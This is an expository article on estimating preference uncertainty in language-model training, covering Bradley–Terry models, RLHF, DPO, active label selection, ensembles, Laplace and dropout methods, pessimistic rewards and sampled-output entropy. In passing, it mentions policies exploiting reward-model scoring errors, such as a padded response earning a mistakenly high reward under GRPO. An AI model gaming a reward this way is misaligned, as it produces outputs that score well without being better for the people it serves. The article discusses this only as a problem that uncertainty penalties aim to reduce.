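# Estimating preference uncertainty from a language model's sampled outputs

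## Learning from preferences and the two kinds of uncertainty

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model according to judgements about which of two outputs is better. It comes after pre-training on large amounts of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. But any set of comparisons is finite, so a system trained on it has to extrapolate to all other cases, and it does so much less accurately in some cases than in others.

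An estimate of preference uncertainty is a number that indicates how far to trust a predicted preference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that produce these estimates, describes two main uses for them. Developers can choose the comparisons that most need a label, and they can discount uncertain rewards during training so that the model does not learn to exploit scoring errors.

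### From two responses to a trained policy

Suppose the prompt $x$ is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". The language model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi$. It is a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the complete response $y$ given the prompt. Two samples from it, $y_1$ and $y_2$, will usually differ. One might explain in plain words how air scatters sunlight, while the other uses the term "wavelength" in every sentence. A person, or a second language model called a judge, reads both and picks the plain one. That choice is recorded as a preference label, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one.

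A label gives a direction and no distance. To get numbers out of it one needs an assumption about how choices arise, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, called the reward margin, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the probabilities. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

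In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the labels to train a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with weights $\phi$ that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, which amounts to making the observed choices as probable as possible. Then they train the policy to earn high scores without straying too far:

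$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training prompts and the responses that the policy samples for them. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward a given departure from the reference policy must bring to be worthwhile. The higher $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to the reference policy, even where the reward model favours other responses.

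Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The objective therefore already includes a crude allowance for uncertainty, but it uses the same $\beta$ for every prompt, regardless of how accurate the reward model is there.

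Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the separate reward model. It starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question. But solve the equation for the reward and it becomes $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only margins, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy's weights $\theta$ and no reward model:

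$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has multiplied the probability of the plain explanation by 20 and halved that of the other. The implicit rewards are then about 0.30 and −0.07, a margin of 0.37, so the policy implicitly predicts that the plain explanation is preferred 59% of the time. Anyone with access to the two models' probabilities can calculate this.

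The loss also determines how much each label changes the policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that a label's weight in the update is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, the probability that the policy currently gives to the wrong ranking. This probability is 0.12 for a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a margin of 2, and 0.88 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly by the same margin.

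### Scarce labels and the active learning loop

Human preference labels also cost money. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of a human-labelled pair at roughly 1.30 to 1.55 dollars, based on crowdworker costs reported in 2022 and counting only labour. At the lower price, 10,000 labels cost 13,000 dollars. Time can be a tighter limit than money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-modelling project, estimates only 10 to 70 cents a pair, but its annotators, fewer than twenty of them, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison and finished 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months.

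Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic pair, written by one language model and labelled by another, at one or two cents. At every budget where they trained on both kinds of data, synthetic data matched or beat human data, which is a serious reason not to worry about label costs on ordinary tasks. However, the gains from synthetic data flattened out within a few hundred dollars, which they attribute to the quality of the data. On helpfulness, human data eventually overtook synthetic data for two of the three base models, at 13,000 dollars; on summarisation it never did. Labels remain scarce where a cheap language-model judge is not good enough, and Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, say labelling expense is the greatest problem in expert domains and settings with little existing data.

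Active preference learning responds by choosing which comparisons to label instead of taking them at random. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, run it as a loop around DPO:

1. Draw a large random batch of prompts and have the current policy generate two responses to each.
2. Score every candidate with an acquisition function, a formula meant to predict how useful its label would be.
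3. Send only the top-scoring pairs to the labeller.
4. Retrain on all the labels collected so far, starting again from the original weights, and return to step 1 with the improved policy.

With a budget of 1,000 labels and batches of 100, the loop runs ten times. It generates many pairs that nobody labels and repeats the fine-tuning each round, so it makes sense only where labels cost more than computation, an assumption that Muldrew and colleagues state. Melikidze and colleagues use a similar loop, but thirty language models supply the candidate responses and each round updates a reward model. They report comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

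Step 2 is critical because a bad acquisition function wastes the labeling budget on uninformative comparisons. The most natural choice, labeling the comparisons where the model's predictions are most uncertain, has a flaw.

### Two predictions of 50%

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no similar way to find out how the coin will land.

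Preference data contain both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the policy writes two equally good poems about autumn, and readers split evenly between them. For another prompt, it writes two proofs of a theorem, one valid and one with a gap, but the labels so far include too little mathematics for the reward model to distinguish them. The reward model predicts 50% for both pairs.

To see the difference, imagine keeping every reward model that fits the existing labels reasonably well instead of just one. Let $Y$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses, and let $\theta$ now stand for the weights of one of these plausible reward models. The total variance of $Y$ splits in two, as *RewardUQ* sets out:

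$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part is disagreement between the plausible models. The aleatoric part is the randomness that each of them predicts on its own account. With some invented numbers:

| Comparison | What the plausible models predict | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
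|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poems | all of them 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two proofs | half of them 95%, half 5% | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

Suppose we now buy a label for each pair. An expert checks the proofs and finds the first one valid. The combined weight of the models that gave this outcome 95%, rather than 5%, rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the averaged prediction for the pair rises from 50% to about 90%. Predictions about other proofs also change wherever the two groups of models disagreed. For the poems, a reader picks the first. Every plausible model had given that outcome the same probability, so the label favours none of them and the prediction stays at 50%.

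A single reward model outputs a margin of zero in both rows of the table, so its output does not distinguish the poems from the proofs. Telling them apart requires several ordinary reward models or some substitute for them.

The line between the two kinds is less firm than it looks in the table. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that what counts as irreducible depends on how the problem is described, since two classes that overlap when the data have one feature may separate cleanly once a second is added. For example, if half of all poetry readers like rhyme and half dislike it, the even split is noise to a system given only the poems, but the system could learn it if it also had a record of who was asking. *RewardUQ* adopts the common convention that the reward is a fixed function and all the randomness lies in the label. Other work treats the reward itself as noisy.

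Real labels don't separate differences in taste from mistakes either. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labelled the same 50 comparisons per task and agreed on 80% of those about helpfulness but only 60% of those about summaries, which is not far above chance. The samples are small, and the figures can't show how much of the disagreement came from each source.

### Two tests of an uncertainty estimate

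Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, if a reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred in each of ten comparisons, and the first response wins seven, the model is calibrated at that level. If the first response wins four, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across bins of predictions with similar stated probabilities, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

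A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. The order of two responses is arbitrary, so if we count each pair in both orders, a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though its answers don't indicate which response is better. Human disagreement is also a problem, because a majority vote doesn't show whether people were evenly split. Pavlovic describes comparing predictions with the share of people who chose each option instead, which requires many labels for the same item.

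AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well uncertainty scores rank answers. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model gets two comparisons wrong, with uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the AUROC, so it also suits measures that are not probabilities, for which calibration has no direct meaning.

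Neither calibration nor AUROC distinguishes poems from proofs. A prediction of 50% is calibrated over many comparisons of either kind. The model's pick is also wrong about half the time for both, so a score that flags only poems still gets a respectable AUROC if the rest of the test set is easy. An uncertainty estimate can therefore do well on both measures and still select poems for labelling.

The labeller needs the epistemic column of the table. Ensembles approximate it by training several reward models and measuring how far they disagree. Another practice, which takes less compute, samples several responses from one policy, or several verdicts from one judge, and treats the variation among them as the uncertainty. As Zhu and colleagues note, the compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, but there is no second model to train. Muldrew and colleagues choose what to label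 partly in this way, using an entropy computed from sampled responses, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a method modelled on theirs against random selection. All these samples come from one set of weights, while the epistemic term is a variance across many sets of weights, so variation among the samples may not be a good substitute for uncertainty about the reward or the policy.

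## Estimates from many reward models and what they cost

The table of poems and proofs took a set of plausible reward models for granted. Bayes' rule defines that set. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the labels collected so far, and let the prior $p(\theta)$ describe how plausible each setting of the reward model's weights was before any labels arrived. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the distribution after the labels, or posterior, is

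$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each label multiplies a reward model's plausibility by the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. A reward model with weights $\theta$ gives probability $p_\theta$ that the first of two responses wins. Averaging $p_\theta$ over the whole posterior gives the overall prediction, written $\bar p$.

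Ordinary training finds one highly probable setting of the weights and ignores the rest of the posterior distribution. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) try to recover that distribution from a fairly small set of comparisons and one pre-trained language model. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Even a Gaussian approximation needs a covariance for every pair of weights, or $10^{18}$ entries for a network with a billion weights. In practice, researchers build a modest number of reward models, or a distribution over a small part of the network, and hope the result resembles the posterior.

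### Splitting the entropy

The variance split has a counterpart in entropy. For a prediction $p$, the entropy is $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$ (about 0.693 nats) when $p$ is 50%.

The entropy of the averaged prediction, $H(\bar p)$, is the total uncertainty about the label. The average of the models' own entropies, $\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]$, is what would remain on average if we knew the right weights, so it is the aleatoric part. To see what the difference measures, note that $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_\theta$, so $-\bar p \ln \bar p$ is also the average of $-p_\theta \ln \bar p$. The same goes for $1-\bar p$. Subtracting then gives

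$$H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[p_\theta \ln\frac{p_\theta}{\bar p} + (1-p_\theta)\ln\frac{1-p_\theta}{1-\bar p}\right]$$

The bracket is the KL divergence of one model's prediction from the average prediction. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the whole expression measures how much the models disagree. This expression is the mutual information between the label and the weights, $I(Y;\theta)$, and is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

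Suppose three reward models give the first response chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while for another pair all three give 0.5:

| Predictions | Mean | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 each have an entropy of 0.325. Averaging these two entropies with the middle model's 0.693 gives 0.448. The entropy of the models' average prediction is also 0.693, and the remaining 0.245 is due to disagreement between the models.

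Because mutual information is symmetric, the 0.245 nats are also the average amount by which one label for this pair would reduce the entropy of the distribution over reward models. That is 0.35 bits, out of a maximum of one for a yes-or-no answer. This expected reduction makes mutual information attractive for choosing which pairs to label, and Zhou and Biyik (2026) use it as an acquisition function in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They estimate it with the same method as in the table, by drawing reward models and subtracting the average entropy of their predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of models grows. With only a few models it is too low on average, because the mean prediction varies from draw to draw and entropy is concave.

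### Ways to get many reward models

The most direct method is to train a full ensemble of reward models. Gleave and Irving took several copies of a pre-trained language model and replaced the last layer of each with a randomly initialised layer that outputs a reward. They then fine-tuned all the weights of every copy on comparisons. To make the copies differ more, they gave each its own version of the data, in which every comparison had an equal chance of counting twice or not at all. Measuring the uncertainty about a pair of responses means running both through every copy and computing the variance or the mutual information of the predictions.

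The underlying language model accounts for nearly all of that computation, so the reward models often share one. *RewardUQ* tests a version in which the language model stays frozen and processes each prompt and response once. It outputs an embedding, a vector of numbers that summarises the text. Twenty small networks, or heads, each with two layers of 128 units, turn this vector into twenty rewards. Their mean serves as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

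Training the heads requires two additions to the usual loss. The first keeps each head near its own random starting weights, so that the heads continue to differ where the labels don't determine the reward. The second pulls all rewards towards zero, which matters because adding the same constant to both responses' rewards doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose one head scores two responses 3 and 2, while another scores them −3 and −4. Both predict a margin of 1 and a 73% chance that the first response is preferred, so they agree about the preference, but the standard deviation of each response's reward is 4.2. Without the second term, such offsets can make up most of the uncertainty about a single response.

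An ensemble of adapters lies between these two designs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them in each layer. *RewardUQ* uses eight sets of corrections, so the members can differ in how they process the text as well as in how they score the finished embedding.

Osband and colleagues developed epistemic neural networks, which replace an ensemble's separate reward models with one network that takes a random vector, called the epistemic index, along with the text. Each value of the index gives a different reward function. In a common design, the index goes into a small add-on that reads the main network's features. Part of the add-on is random and never trained, and the rest learns to cancel that part's effect on rewards for the training data. For text unlike the training data, different indices still give different rewards.

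Zhou and Biyik leave these networks to future work, noting that the networks focus on joint predictions. The three models above show why joint predictions are useful. The average prediction for a single label is 0.5 both for the pair with predictions 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and for the pair where every model gives 0.5, so it can't distinguish the two pairs. If two readers judge a pair independently, the chance that both pick the first response is the average of the squared predictions, which is 0.357 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. The difference, 0.107, equals the epistemic variance for the first pair.

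Monte Carlo dropout produces many networks from one by leaving dropout on after training. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, and each random mask gives a slightly different network. *RewardUQ* applies it to a policy trained with DPO, just before the layer that outputs token probabilities. Twenty masks give twenty probabilities for the same response, and hence twenty implicit rewards, without a separate reward model. However, the spread of these rewards depends partly on the dropout rate the developer chooses, and it need not match the posterior. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work that found the match poor.

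The last-layer Laplace approximation uses no ensemble at all. The reward is a linear function of the embedding $z$, so $r = \theta^\top z$, and only these final weights are uncertain. Training finds their most probable value. The method then fits a Gaussian around that value, using the curvature of the loss to decide how wide it should be in each direction. The resulting curvature matrix and uncertainty are

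$$H = \sum_{\mathcal{D}} w\,(z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the embeddings of the winning and losing responses, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. The factor $w$ is largest, at 0.25, when the predicted margin is zero. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in setting it to 1, so that a new label changes $H$ by a simple addition. This makes every label count at least four times as much as the derivation warrants.

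Suppose an embedding has two features and $\lambda = w = 1$. If the two responses in each of 99 labelled pairs differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second, then $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with features $(1,0)$ gets an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with $(0,1)$ gets 1. The method therefore assigns high uncertainty to responses that differ from the rest in ways the labelled pairs don't cover.

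### The price of each method

The resources an ensemble needs depend mostly on how much of the language model its members share. In the table, $M$ is the number of members, $d$ is the length of the embedding, and a full pass means running the text through the whole language model.

| Method | Training | Memory | Scoring one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | $M$ complete fine-tuning runs | $M$ language models | $M$ full passes |
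| LoRA ensemble | $M$ lighter runs, each through the whole model | one language model and $M$ adapters | $M$ full passes |
| Heads on a frozen model | $M$ small networks | one language model and $M$ heads | one full pass |
| Epistemic neural network | one run with many random indices | one language model and a small add-on | one full pass, then a small one per index |
| Dropout before the last layer | one fine-tuning run | the policy and the reference policy | one full pass through each, then the last layer once per mask |
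| Last-layer Laplace | one linear layer and one matrix | one language model and a $d \times d$ matrix | one full pass and one matrix–vector product |

Five separate models of 8 billion parameters occupy 80 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, not counting the memory needed for training. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, twenty heads of the size used in *RewardUQ* have about 11 million weights in total, or 22 megabytes. The Laplace matrix takes 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry. On machines with four large GPUs, *RewardUQ* tested heads and Laplace on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion because of the computation required.

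Methods that change only the last layer can still be slow. Zhou and Biyik compared training times for small networks that learn rewards for simulated robots and mazes from 60 comparisons. One baseline samples last-layer weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a long random walk through the plausible values, and needs more than a thousand steps after every new label. It took over forty times as long as their own method, and an ensemble of five took about five times as long. Their method keeps a Gaussian over 200 directions in weight space and updates it from the newest label alone, while the other methods retrain on all the labels. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their method would work at the scale of large language models.

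A developer who trains a reward model and has access to its embeddings can hardly justify sampling as a way to save compute. Scoring a response with twenty heads takes little more compute than scoring it with one, whereas sampling ten responses means generating ten texts token by token, which can easily take more compute than the estimate it replaces. Sampling is easier to justify when the developer is going to generate the samples anyway, or has no reward model to attach the heads to, as in DPO. The case for it is strongest when the preferences come from a judge behind a commercial interface that exposes neither weights nor embeddings.

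The methods that need less compute, such as heads and Laplace, can also miss uncertainty that comes from the embedding, because all their variation enters after it. If the frozen model gives the valid proof and the flawed proof nearly the same embedding, every head gives them nearly the same reward. All the predictions are then close to 50% and the mutual information is close to zero, so the results don't distinguish the proofs from the poems. A full ensemble could in principle detect the problem, because its members can learn different embeddings.

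### How closely the estimates follow the errors

Gleave and Irving tested whether full ensembles do so in practice. They used human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Testing an epistemic estimate against human labels is difficult because nobody knows the true probability that people prefer a given summary. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated it as an oracle. They drew artificial labels from its predictions, trained ensembles on a subset of these labels, and measured each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

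The rank correlation between this error and the variance across members was 0.25 for an ensemble of three. The best result they found was 0.36, for an ensemble of 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance explained. Resampling the data for each member made no significant difference. When they trained on human labels, the ensembles' averaged probabilities were well calibrated. The ensembles therefore estimated total uncertainty well but its epistemic part poorly, and choosing comparisons by the epistemic part did not beat choosing at random.

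Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach a correlation of 1, so 0.36 is better than it seems. Variance across the posterior predicts the likely size of the error, and a prediction with a wide spread can still happen to be right. The highest possible correlation depends on how much the true uncertainty differs between pairs, which the experiment did not establish. Still, the estimates failed to improve label selection, which suggests that they were flawed. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pre-trained model. Extrapolating from the rise between 3 and 42 members, they guess that thousands might be enough. They also suggest pre-training several smaller language models separately, which would remove the common starting point but lose much of the saving from sharing one.

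The results are from 2022 and cover one task. *RewardUQ* is more recent and broader, and compares heads, adapters, dropout and Laplace on three training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. It tests them on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. The main score rises with the share of correct predictions that are confident and falls with the share of wrong predictions that are confident. A method that gets 800 pairs right and 200 wrong, and is confident about 500 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, scores 0.48. Without the 40 confident mistakes, it would score 0.60.

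Laplace did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three training sets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Heads and Laplace did much better on models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, than on general-purpose language models. On the general-purpose models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the rest of the network. This would be expected if uncertainty at the last layer depends on what the embedding contains. Gains from size tapered off, which *RewardUQ* attributes to the overconfidence of larger models. The intervals from the ensemble of heads became much less reliable when the starting model was a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

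I would be wary of reading the effect of the starting model as an effect on uncertainty alone.

The main score also rises with accuracy, and a starting model trained on millions of comparisons ranks more pairs correctly whichever uncertainty method is used. Such starting models are least likely to exist in the specialised domains where labels are scarcest. *RewardUQ* leaves out full ensembles of separately fine-tuned models, and it doesn't test whether better scores lead to better policies.

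Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead discarded the half of the test responses with the highest uncertainty and measured how well the model predicted ratings for the rest. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, the mean squared error was 1.48 on a random half, 0.95 on the half kept using dropout's uncertainty estimates, and 0.47 on the half kept using an ensemble's. Most of the ensemble's improvement came from selecting responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. The share of rating variation that the predictions explained rose only from 56% on the random half to 63% on the ensemble's half. Together with the errors, these shares imply that the ratings had a variance of about 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the ensemble's half.

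The paper's own method, a single model that predicts a range of possible ratings, beat both with an error of 0.38. But as with AUROC, a measure can do well on this test by finding only the cases on which raters disagree.

### Lowering uncertain rewards during training

Developers can also use these estimates to discount uncertain rewards while the policy trains. A pessimistic reward lowers the score of a response when the reward models disagree about it:

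$$\tilde r(x,y) = \mu(x,y) - \lambda\, s^2(x,y)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the models' rewards for the response, $s^2$ is their variance, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Other versions use the plain mean or the lowest reward that any model gives. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Imagine an adversary who may replace the distribution over rewards, $p$, with a worse one, $q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The worst outcome is

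$$\min_q \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescales, which moves weight towards low scores. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty prevents any change and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the result is the lowest score. If the rewards are Gaussian, the formula reduces exactly to $\mu - s^2/(2\beta)$, so $\lambda$ equals $1/(2\beta)$. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set this $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in the policy's objective, though they note that the two can differ.

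The Gaussian assumption matters most when $\beta$ is small. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, for a mean of 1.2:

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus $s^2/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.02 |

In the last row, the variance penalty takes the reward far below −2, the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, which have too few models to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. They report no experiments.

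Small ensembles don't estimate the variance well either. For $M$ independent draws from a Gaussian, the relative standard error of the sample variance is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 71% for five members and 32% for twenty. Reducing it to 10% takes 201 members. With $\lambda = 5$ and a true variance of 0.2, the penalty should be 1, but an ensemble of five will often give anything from 0.3 to 1.7. A policy that searches for high scores will also tend to find responses whose variance was underestimated. Real ensembles do worse than the formula implies, because members that start from the same model share errors that adding more members won't reveal.

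There is still some evidence that penalties help. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response. The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and the largest gap between three such models to capture epistemic uncertainty. Both were higher on arithmetic problems, which stood in for unfamiliar material, so the two measures don't separate the kinds of uncertainty cleanly. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the trained policy beat the SFT model in 60.2% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. Penalising responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold gave better results at all three thresholds they tried, and the most lenient threshold did best. However, Lou and colleagues describe these as runs with the single model, whose uncertainty is the predicted variance.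 The gain therefore supports penalising uncertain responses, but doesn't show that disagreement between models is useful.

All of these penalties need an uncertainty for each response. Pan and colleagues show why with an example from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In their example, a padded response mistakenly gets a reward of 20, while a helpful one gets 8. The group's four rewards average 9. Subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the padded response an advantage of +1.66 and the helpful one −0.15, so training makes the padded response more likely and the helpful one less likely. A penalty on the padded response alone would correct this.

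Subtracting the same penalty from all four rewards would change nothing, since their average falls by the same amount. It would also have no effect in the KL-regularised objective, because a constant shared by all responses to a prompt cancels with the change in $Z(x)$. A measure that gives one number per prompt, such as the entropy of the policy's responses, can be used to weight prompts in training, but not to identify which response has the unreliable reward.

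## The entropy of a model's sampled responses

A policy assigns a probability to every possible response, so developers can measure how widely its answers to a prompt vary without training a reward model. The usual measure is predictive entropy. For a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$ it is

$$H(\pi \mid x) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every complete response $y$. The term $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$ is the surprisal of a response, which is high when the response is improbable. The entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by the probability of each response. Suppose a policy has only four possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 2.079 nats, so the entropy is 1.213 nats. The entropy would be 1.386 nats if the four responses were equally likely, and zero if the policy always gave the same response.

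A real policy has far too many responses to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens. Developers therefore use a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the sum over all responses with an average over a few samples:

1. Sample $N$ responses to the prompt from the policy.
2. For each response, add up the log probabilities of its tokens. The model generates each token conditional on the ones before it, so the total is the log probability of the whole response.
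3. Average the $N$ totals and change the sign.

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \ln \pi\big(y_{n,t} \mid x,\, y_{n,<t}\big)$$

If eight samples from the four-response policy contain the first response five times, the second twice and the third once, the estimate is 1.04 nats. The standard error for eight samples from this policy is 0.20 nats, so it is common for an estimate to be this far from the true entropy.

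*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) presents a version of this estimator for machine translation and speech recognition. It applies the estimator to an ensemble of models to isolate the disagreement between them. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) keeps the sampling but drops the ensemble because of the compute it requires. With only one model, there is no disagreement to isolate, so the estimate is the entropy of that model's output distribution.

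### From reasoning problems to preference labels

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, used entropy to choose which questions a person should write worked solutions for. Their method, active prompting, puts these solutions into a model's prompt to improve its reasoning. They sampled ten answers to each of up to 1,000 questions and computed the entropy of the final-answer frequencies for each question. Nine answers of "12" and one of "15" give 0.325 nats, while an even split between the two gives 0.693. A person then wrote out the reasoning for the four to eight questions with the highest entropy, the number depending on the task.

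With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model, accuracy averaged 81.6% over eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 79.4% when the same annotation procedure started from randomly chosen questions. These questions have short answers that can match exactly, and at most one answer is right, so if the model gives several different answers, some of them must be wrong.

Muldrew and colleagues applied the idea to preference labels, where neither condition holds. They estimate the entropy from the log probabilities of complete responses, with $N = 8$, and favour the prompts with the highest values. They justify this by citing Kadavath and colleagues as showing that predictive entropy is a well-calibrated measure of uncertainty. But an entropy in nats is not a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense. Evidence that entropy predicts wrong answers to factual questions would also not show that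 it finds the prompts on which a policy has most to learn about people's preferences.

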